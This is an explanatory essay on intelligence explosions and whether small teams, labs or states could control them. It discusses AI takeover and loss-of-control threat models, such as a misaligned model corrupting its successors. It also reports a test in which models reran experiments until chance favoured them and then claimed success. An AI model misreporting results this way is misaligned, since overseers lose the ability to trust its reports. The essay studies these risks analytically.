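# Governments and the control of an intelligence explosion

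## What an intelligence explosion is and who might control one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mostly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a handful of researchers discussed it. In 2026 the leading AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research their models do, and a British government institute publishes advice on how to track this. Whoever runs the leading systems during the rise could gain great power over everyone else. They could also lose control of those systems, which would harm everyone.

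### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic description of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, setting off an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, Good wrote, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

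Good opened his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the twentieth century ended. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the name "singularity" for the event, complained that Good had not pursued its disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

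The argument gives a reason to expect good machines to produce better ones, but no reason to expect each round of improvement to be large or quick. It also starts from a machine that is superior at everything, whereas the loop that governments are now concerned with began with models that were useful for some parts of research and poor at others.

### The feedback loop and its speed

Building an AI model involves proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Models now do some of this work. If they help build a better model, that model can do more of the work, and its successor can do more still. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the final stage of this process, when no human needs to intervene. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics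 of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole process, including stages at which people still do almost all the work.

The loop may not lead to an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and computing power, or compute, may run short. Work that people still do themselves also limits the overall speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already met this limit because its models write code faster than its staff can review it. Ord says progress might only speed up by a constant factor, or might speed up briefly and then slow again. He shows mathematically that the outcome depends heavily on how long each cycle of the loop takes.

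Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, by their estimate, and the compute available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Once the two workforces were similar in size, the AI one would soon be far larger. The argument assumes that the trends of early 2025 hold until that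 point. Progress would be faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as drug development, where experiments are expensive or take years.

Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

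### Power over others, and loss of control

A project's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of the next project. In an ordinary market, a six-month lead means a somewhat better product, but when AI capability is climbing steeply, it may mean a considerably more powerful system. For this reason, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At the extreme, the leading project would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the rest of the world. If a person or group used advanced AI under their command to seize lasting, unchecked power, that would be a human takeover.

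However, the front-runner may not control its own systems. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. An AI takeover is the loss of human control over the future to misaligned systems. Ord gives several reasons why a fast loop raises this danger. It would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research or public deliberation. Bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. A single misaligned model used to develop its successors could also deliberately corrupt all of them.

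Some researchers hope instead that automated research will produce a breakthrough in alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reports this hope, and also that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted in September 2026 that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

### How far the loop has closed

As of December 2026, AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct it. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In May of that year, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that figure overstates the true gain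 because it measures the quantity of code, not its value. According to Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of labour by agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every human workday. Both companies are describing products they sell, and a workday of agent labour may not be worth as much as a human one.

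Research has proved harder to hand over to AI than coding. Anthropic describes a trial in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

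A test by the research group Epoch AI had a very different result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance made their methods look good, then reported success. Newer models failed to match the human technique even though they had probably memorised the paper describing it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their test covered one technique and Anthropic's trial covered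 one problem, so AI's performance on research in general could differ considerably from either figure.

People still mostly decide what to work on. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, notes that decisions such as what to build or whether to continue a project make up a very small part of the output of OpenAI's agents. That may change. Anthropic collected moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had, in hindsight, chosen the wrong next step, and asked its models what they would have done. A model acting as judge rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

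Long reports that OpenAI's next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic expects AI to do much of the work while people continue to set directions and judge results. It thinks a stall is unlikely and full self-improvement is plausible. Opinion outside the companies is divided. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records where experts agreed and disagreed when they met in July 2025 to discuss how far the automation could go.

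### Who might be in charge

Five kinds of actor could hold the leading systems when the loop closes, or could tell the holders what to do with them.

The smallest group that might control an intelligence explosion is a few dozen people with modest funding, such as a start-up or an academic team. It has talented people and can act without anyone's permission, but it owns little compute and cannot force anyone to do anything. Automation helps such a group because, as Anthropic puts it, a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. But Anthropic also expects that under full self-improvement the supply of compute would largely set the pace, and a small group has to rent its compute from a larger organization. The same few dozen people would be in a much stronger position if they ran a large AI laboratory.

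A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It has the strongest models before anyone else and employs the people who know how to build the next ones. It decides which models to release and which to keep for its own research. It can also stop development, though Anthropic concedes that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who leads and achieve much less than a joint pause. But it depends on investors and, often, on other companies' data centres.

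Very large technology companies own those data centres. Google and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from their other businesses and release a new model to an enormous number of users within days. Google also trains frontier models, so it belongs under both headings. A company of this size can bargain with governments, but it has offices, assets and executives within reach of their courts.

A state has authority over every company on its territory, even if it owns no frontier model. It writes the law and can order a company to hand over information or stop work. It can classify research as secret and imprison people who reveal it. It has police, armed forces, and spies who can steal a rival's models or protect its own. It can use taxes to fund a project that never earns a return. But few states employ many people who know how to train a frontier model, and a state's laws are much harder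 to enforce outside its borders.

A coalition of states can do more than one state alone. Its members can pool money and compute, deny advanced chips to outsiders, or accept common limits and inspect one another. A worldwide slowdown would need roughly this kind of cooperation. According to Anthropic, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, but a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Coalitions also take time to form, and a member that cheats while the others hold back could take the lead.

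### The arrival of governments

Good wrote of a machine that would tell "us" how to control it, but did not say who "us" might be. Many early writers imagined that a few gifted researchers would build the first such system while governments took no notice. Vinge thought the event might surprise even the people responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He also argued that governments could not prevent it with a ban. Even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it, the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

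Governments have now arrived. They test frontier models, buy them for their own use and restrict exports of the chips that run them, and they deal with companies far larger than anything in the early stories. The picture of the unnoticed team may therefore be out of date. Vinge's point about competition may not be, since a government that fears a rival state has the same reason to press on as a company that fears a rival firm. Four positions have formed on who should steer:

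- A small group can still decide the outcome, if it reaches the critical capability first and acts before larger institutions respond.
- One project led by a democratic state should build the most advanced AI, because only a state can protect such work and answer to the public for it.
- Many companies should build it under the law, so that none of them, and no government, holds all the power.
- States should restrain one another, by threat or by treaty, so that none can race to superintelligence alone.

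The people who hold these positions part ways on five questions of fact and judgement:

- Will governments notice an intelligence explosion in time and take control of it?
- What does it take, in money, compute and people, to compete at the frontier?
- Does a lead of a few months become lasting control?
- Do governments make the race more careful or less?
- Who bears the risk under each arrangement?

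## The case that a small group can decide the outcome

The belief that a few careful people could decide the outcome of an intelligence explosion owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded an institute in 2000 to build an AI capable of starting one. Yudkowsky (2008) explained his reasoning in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he sorted plans for avoiding catastrophe by how many people must cooperate for them to work.

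### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy, which Yudkowsky dismissed as unworkable, fails if even one person or small group defects. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades, and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. Yudkowsky wrote that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than changing world politics, so anyone who has the choice should use a local strategy.

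In his view, whether anyone has the choice depends on how much damage a single AI system can do, which is a fact of nature that laws cannot change. If the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of well-behaved AIs can protect people from a few bad ones, ordinary law might be enough. Legislators could require researchers to report their safety methods and penalise those whose systems did harm. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but humanity would survive them.

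Yudkowsky thought a first-mover effect more likely, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of ability. This requires that the first AI across the threshold be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile or indifferent. It also requires that, if the AI is "Friendly", his word for an AI that reliably wants what is good for people, it be able to stop any hostile AI from arising or doing harm. Somebody then has to solve the safety problem only once, in one place, but they have to get it right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

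He expected a sudden crossing by analogy with nuclear physics. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each fission caused on average *k* further fissions. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi ran the reactor at *k* = 1.0006. About 1,200 generations of neutrons passed in two minutes, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly 2, so the intensity doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,670 and then the process stops. At 1.0006, it can continue without limit. Fermi's team added material slowly, layer by layer, but the reactor's behaviour still changed completely at the fifty-seventh layer.

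The analogy explains how steady work could produce an abrupt change, but it gives no estimate of *k* for AI. *k* also doesn't have to stay constant. It falls as the AI improves if good ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise theory for calculating the answer. He argued that planners should prepare for the sudden case anyway, because a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If AI turned out to grow slowly, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and would still have the safety research.

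In one race that Yudkowsky imagined, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival does, builds molecular machines six hours before it, and uses those hours to disable the rival. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, and its makers won a Nobel Prize but gained no power over their competitors. AlphaFold is a narrow tool with no plans of its own, so this hardly refutes Yudkowsky, but it does suggest that an ability that looks decisive in theory may be one step among many.

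The plan also assumed that computing power was not the main obstacle. Yudkowsky thought that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, whereas a country that wants a nuclear bomb also needs large, visible plants to enrich uranium. A careful team would therefore not need a supercomputer. But better hardware would let people build AI with less understanding of what they were doing, and Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The team would therefore have limited time to finish its work.

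### The institute's plan to build it

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Around 2003 it gave up that assumption and made safety its central problem. For about another decade, though, it still expected that it or a very similar group would build the first such system.

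The reasoning appears most plainly in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a meeting between MIRI and several sceptics. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but it would need a project far more concerned with safety than any he could see. He had little hope of handing results to another team that was about to finish an AI, because he thought safety had to shape the design from the start.

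That belief put MIRI's team at a disadvantage, because it would have to do more work than its rivals and still finish first. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said at the same meeting that the quickest route to general AI was probably a massive jumble of machine-learning methods, built very differently from a system designed for safety. Two of the sceptics doubted that the extra work was necessary. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did, the later in development they could add its results. Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, asked why a vision system trained by ordinary statistical methods should make a larger system unsafe. If they were right, researchers could make other people's AI safer, and a small team would not need to win a race.

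MIRI also changed its view of what the finished AI should do. It first planned a "sovereign", an AI that would act on its own judgement for humanity's benefit, guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. From about 2015 Yudkowsky and his colleagues turned to a more limited system that would carry out a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe. The usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI models. In 2017 MIRI described its goal as the least capable safe system that could end the period of acute danger.

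A pivotal act requires less of the AI, since nobody has to write down what a good future looks like, but the people behind it would still be imposing their decision on everyone else. It may also be hard to find an act that works. If someone destroyed every GPU, manufacturers could start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. To prevent that, the group would have to keep stopping people indefinitely, which would mean exercising one of the main powers of a government.

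### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this whole picture in an online debate in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants money from a venture capitalist. The company has a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

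The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was years ahead of nearly everyone and had a skilled team using its own tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

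Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one victory supplies the resources for the next. It narrows when competitors can learn what the leader is doing, follow the same standards or need one another's products. Farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than some earlier transitions had, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected the same of AI.

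Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also pointed out that Engelbart had every reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists, whereas AI projects with different values that think they are racing for an enormous prize will share much less.

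Events since 2008 have mostly supported Hanson's view. Several companies have built AI systems of similar ability using related methods, many of them published. But for most of that time, AI contributed little to its own improvement. So although the record is good evidence about how developers approach Yudkowsky's threshold, it is weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

### A new method that needs little compute

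Training a leading AI model takes enormous data centres, which seems to rule out small groups. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that this is true only of the current method. He does not think that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm with what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

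Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without the design being modified for each job. Byrnes infers that some compact algorithm can do all this and that AI researchers have not found it. He guesses, from his views about which computations the brain performs, that a single gaming GPU could train and run a system as capable and as fast as a person. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of further work might take it to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that assumes today's methods, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

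Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm by arguing that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. His general point stands, but he also predicted that language models would be just another useful tool in the search for the new algorithm, much as Google is. If they turn out to be much more than that, the companies with the most AI researchers will probably find the algorithm first.

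Other critics doubt that the work could stay small or hidden. A learning system has to test what it has learned, which may be expensive from the start. Neuroscientists have also long looked for the brain's algorithm, so finding it in the next few years would be surprising. One reply is that researchers have only recently been able to afford as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime.

Even if Byrnes is right, his scenario gives little reason to hope that one careful team will win. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could build the system once the method was known. A responsible team could build cheap AI without depending on a large company, but so could all the others. Byrnes hopes that the people looking for the algorithm keep failing until someone has worked out how to make it safe.

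### How larger organisations could stop a small team

If 30 people have a promising idea but need three more years to finish, a large company can outspend them immediately and run hundreds of experiments while they wait for the results of one. That advantage matters a great deal if Hanson is right that progress takes thousands of small insights. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb. Einstein supplied only the initial theory, and other people had to turn it into a weapon.

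The company can also hire members of the team by offering them higher pay and more compute than they could get anywhere else. Someone who leaves takes the team's ideas with them, even without copying any files. Or the company can buy the whole group. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after it began as a small start-up aiming to build general AI.

Copying is easier still, because the team has to show results to raise money, and competitors learn from those results which approach works. They can then skip the failed attempts and put far more computing power behind the successful one. In 2018 MIRI tried to protect itself from this by keeping most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish.

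Finally, a state can use its legal powers to take over the project. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argues that powerful militaries would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Moving abroad might not help. In a discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a blog post on strategy, someone asked whether a safety team could work on a seastead, a floating settlement outside national waters. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied that if governments cared enough for the location to matter, a small independent group would most likely not be the one to build AI. He considered this good news because it would mean that people in power were taking the subject seriously.

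All these responses take time. The small team can escape them only if its system goes from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone important notices, so the speed of takeoff matters more to the plan than it may seem. *Book review* (2008), on the blog Bayesian Investor, called Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible but said his argument hardly needed them, because it required only that being first brought an important advantage. That may be right about first movers in general. A government or a giant company could take two years over an intelligence explosion and still come out ahead, but a team of thirty probably could not, because a larger organisation would have time to hire them, copy them or shut them down.

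### Wei Dai's case against the plan

A small team has to work quickly and in secret to avoid being copied or seized. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued against the institute's plan since 2004, said in 2025 that this need for speed and secrecy alone made it a bad plan. He thinks the arguments available at the time were enough to reject it, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Its defenders usually say it was worth a try because nobody could have known in advance how hard alignment would be.

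Dai's main objection is that a small, secret team cannot check its own work. Some dangers are what he calls illegible, meaning that the people building the system may not notice or understand them. He compares the problem with cryptography, where experts have published systems with mathematical proofs of security and a research community with good reasons to look for mistakes has examined them. Some of these systems still turned out to be insecure years later, because the proofs had made wrong assumptions about what an attacker could do. Friendly AI is a harder and less familiar problem, and it also involves unsolved questions in philosophy. Yudkowsky had said that he was willing to tackle all of those questions himself if necessary, and Dai asked who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher.

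Dai also asked what would give such a team the right to act. A defender of the plan had imagined the team following a sane and moral process to decide how to govern the result. Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down such a process, and he did not see how one could be compatible with speed and secrecy.

Dai's remaining worry was that the attempt would speed up other people's attempts. Shane Legg came across the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and he later co-founded DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One person who replied to Dai thought this confused the effects of trying to build AI with the effects of Yudkowsky's talks and introductions. DeepMind's founders probably did not expect MIRI to succeed and were not trying to beat it. The talks and introductions may well have sped up the race, but Yudkowsky could have done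 both without trying to build anything, and they also helped create the field of AI safety. This correction seems fair, but it does not affect the other objections.

The same person, who admitted to partly playing devil's advocate, gave a broader answer to those objections. They argued that someone was going to build superintelligence, and that a large official project, such as an AI version of the physics laboratory CERN, would have the same faults. It would still rely on its own amateur philosophy and overlook the illegible dangers, and its senior staff could seize enormous power. It would also expose the whole world to a risk that most people did not want, and if it stopped to seek their agreement, someone else would build superintelligence first. An official project would be more respectable, but the outcome would probably be worse than if MIRI had built the system in 2010.

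This reply weakens the case for the official project more than it strengthens the case for the small one. An official project can at least invite outsiders to inspect its work, though it might well refuse, whereas a team that depends on secrecy can hardly do so.

Another participant thought that nobody should build general AI, but that if someone was certain to do so, a group with a real solution might be right to go first, even without a good answer about governance. A group without a solution would not build. Dai disagreed because people tend to believe that they are careful and that others are reckless. He would want thousands of excellent researchers to examine the solution for years or decades, as cryptographers do with a new public standard. He also thought the world had been lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short, because if they had come closer to working, the institute itself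 would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

### The turn to an international halt

MIRI's technical work stalled without any large actor having to stop it, and in 2020 its leaders reported that the research it had been doing in private had largely failed. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought someone needed to carry out a pivotal act, but he had very little hope that anyone would.

The following year MIRI put policy ahead of research. Its first aim became an agreement among the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it has since drafted a treaty. Ten years earlier Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, had described the main task as research. He worried less that the wrong people would build AI than that nobody knew how to build it safely. By 2025 waiting for a solution looked much more dangerous. MIRI's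 *The Problem* opens with the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can, and adds that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He assumed that anyone with ordinary computers and the right idea could build AI. If AI instead requires huge data centres, the few states that host them or control the supply of chips could enforce a halt without everyone's consent. The kind of discovery Byrnes expects would take that power away.

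## The case for one project led by a democratic state

A state that can stop others from building superintelligence can also build it itself. Some writers think a democratic state should build it by bringing the best researchers and most of the computing power into a single project under its command. Like Yudkowsky, they believe whoever first reaches an intelligence explosion may decide what happens afterwards, but they disagree with him about who should be trusted to go first.

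### Why a state would want its own project

Shulman and Armstrong explained a state's motives in a short paper of 2011, when Carl Shulman worked at Yudkowsky's institute.

They worried about how fast AI could invent new weapons. They did not think automated weapons alone would upset the balance between great powers, because a country with slightly worse drones can still use nuclear missiles to deter an attack. But suppose a state has sole access to advanced AI for a few months and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. Until its rivals start their own, they may be many generations of technology behind, even though they trail by only months. A lead of many generations might let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, though a lead of one generation probably would not.

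Gaps of months or years between national projects have occurred before. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project and Britain had formally taken part in it. Keeping the American monopoly after 1945 would have required enormous spending and a great many deaths. A state in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep a monopoly with far less of both. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that governments would have strong reasons to push AI research forward and to control any system able to start an intelligence explosion, because some would not trust their rivals with so much power and others would want it for themselves.

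This was a prediction about states, not a recommendation. The paper also warned that a race would favour whoever worried least about accidents, and that a national monopoly could end in permanent totalitarianism.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. In *The Project*, part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it insane to think the US government will let a start-up develop superintelligence, and asks readers to imagine Uber improvising the atom bomb. He predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, the leading laboratories are still separate companies.

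Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and clumsily, and it was slow to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. For months in 1941, an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner would prefer the government to start early on AI because good security takes years to build.

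The reason Aschenbrenner stresses most is espionage. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect them once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. The government would also have to guard the data centres. He argues that without these measures, an American company's safety precautions would be pointless, because a less careful government would soon be running the same system.

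He also objects to letting a chief executive command something so powerful. A chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would do most of their work. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record of restraining armed governments. But a general's refusal is effective only if the army still needs generals. If AI replaces soldiers as well as engineers, that protection disappears, and a state monopoly could be abused too.

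Finally, Aschenbrenner thinks a single project could use its lead to make the technology safer. Competing companies might all rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a project well ahead of its foreign rivals would have time to wait. He imagines its leaders looking at ambiguous safety measurements and considering a three-month delay, just as they hear that China has stolen the weights. He thinks regulators are too slow to make such decisions, but he is not confident that a government would decide well. Other writers doubt that it would use its lead to improve safety.

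The project would include allies. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including dictatorships, could share the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

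Not all of these arguments require a merger. The government could guard three companies against spies, though at greater expense than guarding one, and it could restrain chief executives by law. The argument about using a lead to slow down comes closest to requiring a single project, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by another.

The idea gained some official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the proposal as a centralised, state-led effort to coordinate private companies. The Commission's phrase is about speed, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted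 a lead partly so that the project could slow down without falling behind.

### What the Gladstone investigation found

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed study of how such a project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers.

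In November 2024 they visited a large data centre, worth about $2 billion, with some of the former special forces operators. One operator said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Simple additions could have blocked the cheapest versions of the attack.

Other weaknesses would be harder to fix. Many essential parts come from China, and people have found hidden electronics in Chinese-made transformers. One Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the world's supply of a small chip that monitors a server and keeps running even when the server is off. An attacker who controlled that chip would have privileged access to the server. The investigators also watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model by measuring how much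 power its hardware used.

Security inside the laboratories was poor too. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model unnoticed. He said managers knew about the flaws but didn't fix them for months. A spy may not even need the weights. Researchers said that some ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. The intelligence professionals said the Chinese state pressures researchers through their relatives in China. But many of the best people in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, so a project that excluded them would lose much of its talent.

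Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its laboratories. China can spy on American companies, but American agencies legally cannot, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. One security expert thought it would take 18 months to two years to protect a laboratory against most operations by leading intelligence services. Stopping their most determined efforts would almost certainly require new data centres, which Harris and Harris would put far from cities.

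Outsiders cannot check much of this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version blacks out important technical details. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory comes from former officials whose job was to look for spies, which may make them too quick to suspect spying. But the investigators describe several specific weaknesses and cite public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms.

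The findings support government help with security more strongly than one giant project. A single site would be a tempting target, and Harris and Harris say nobody could hide its energy use. They advise against splitting the project between distant sites because spies could tap the links. They therefore argue that American agencies would have to disrupt China's AI work from the first day, as well as defend their own.

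The paper admits that this could escalate, possibly to nuclear war, but argues that a private race carries similar dangers. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls the problem the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of the project believe, China has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence.

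### Public ownership as a democratic demand

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, makes a quite different argument for state control in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries away from their owners. He calls AI a question of sovereignty. A few very rich people control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction, and he thinks the public should take it from them.

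Ackerman points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent and still works at the company. Many people suspect such forecasts are advertising meant to impress investors before the companies sell shares. The public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot tell whether they are building something lethal or committing fraud. Ackerman thinks people should not have to trust the owners in either case.

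He would pay the owners nothing and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that the Act allows the government to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of essential goods. The government might use it to take so much computing power that private laboratories could no longer train leading models. Even that would be legally contested without approval from Congress or the courts. Outright confiscation would be harder still, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

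Ackerman's argument also does not lead naturally to the project Aschenbrenner wants. A public that owned the laboratories could decide to build more slowly, or not at all. Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and a secret defence project would put it there permanently.

### How the project would be built

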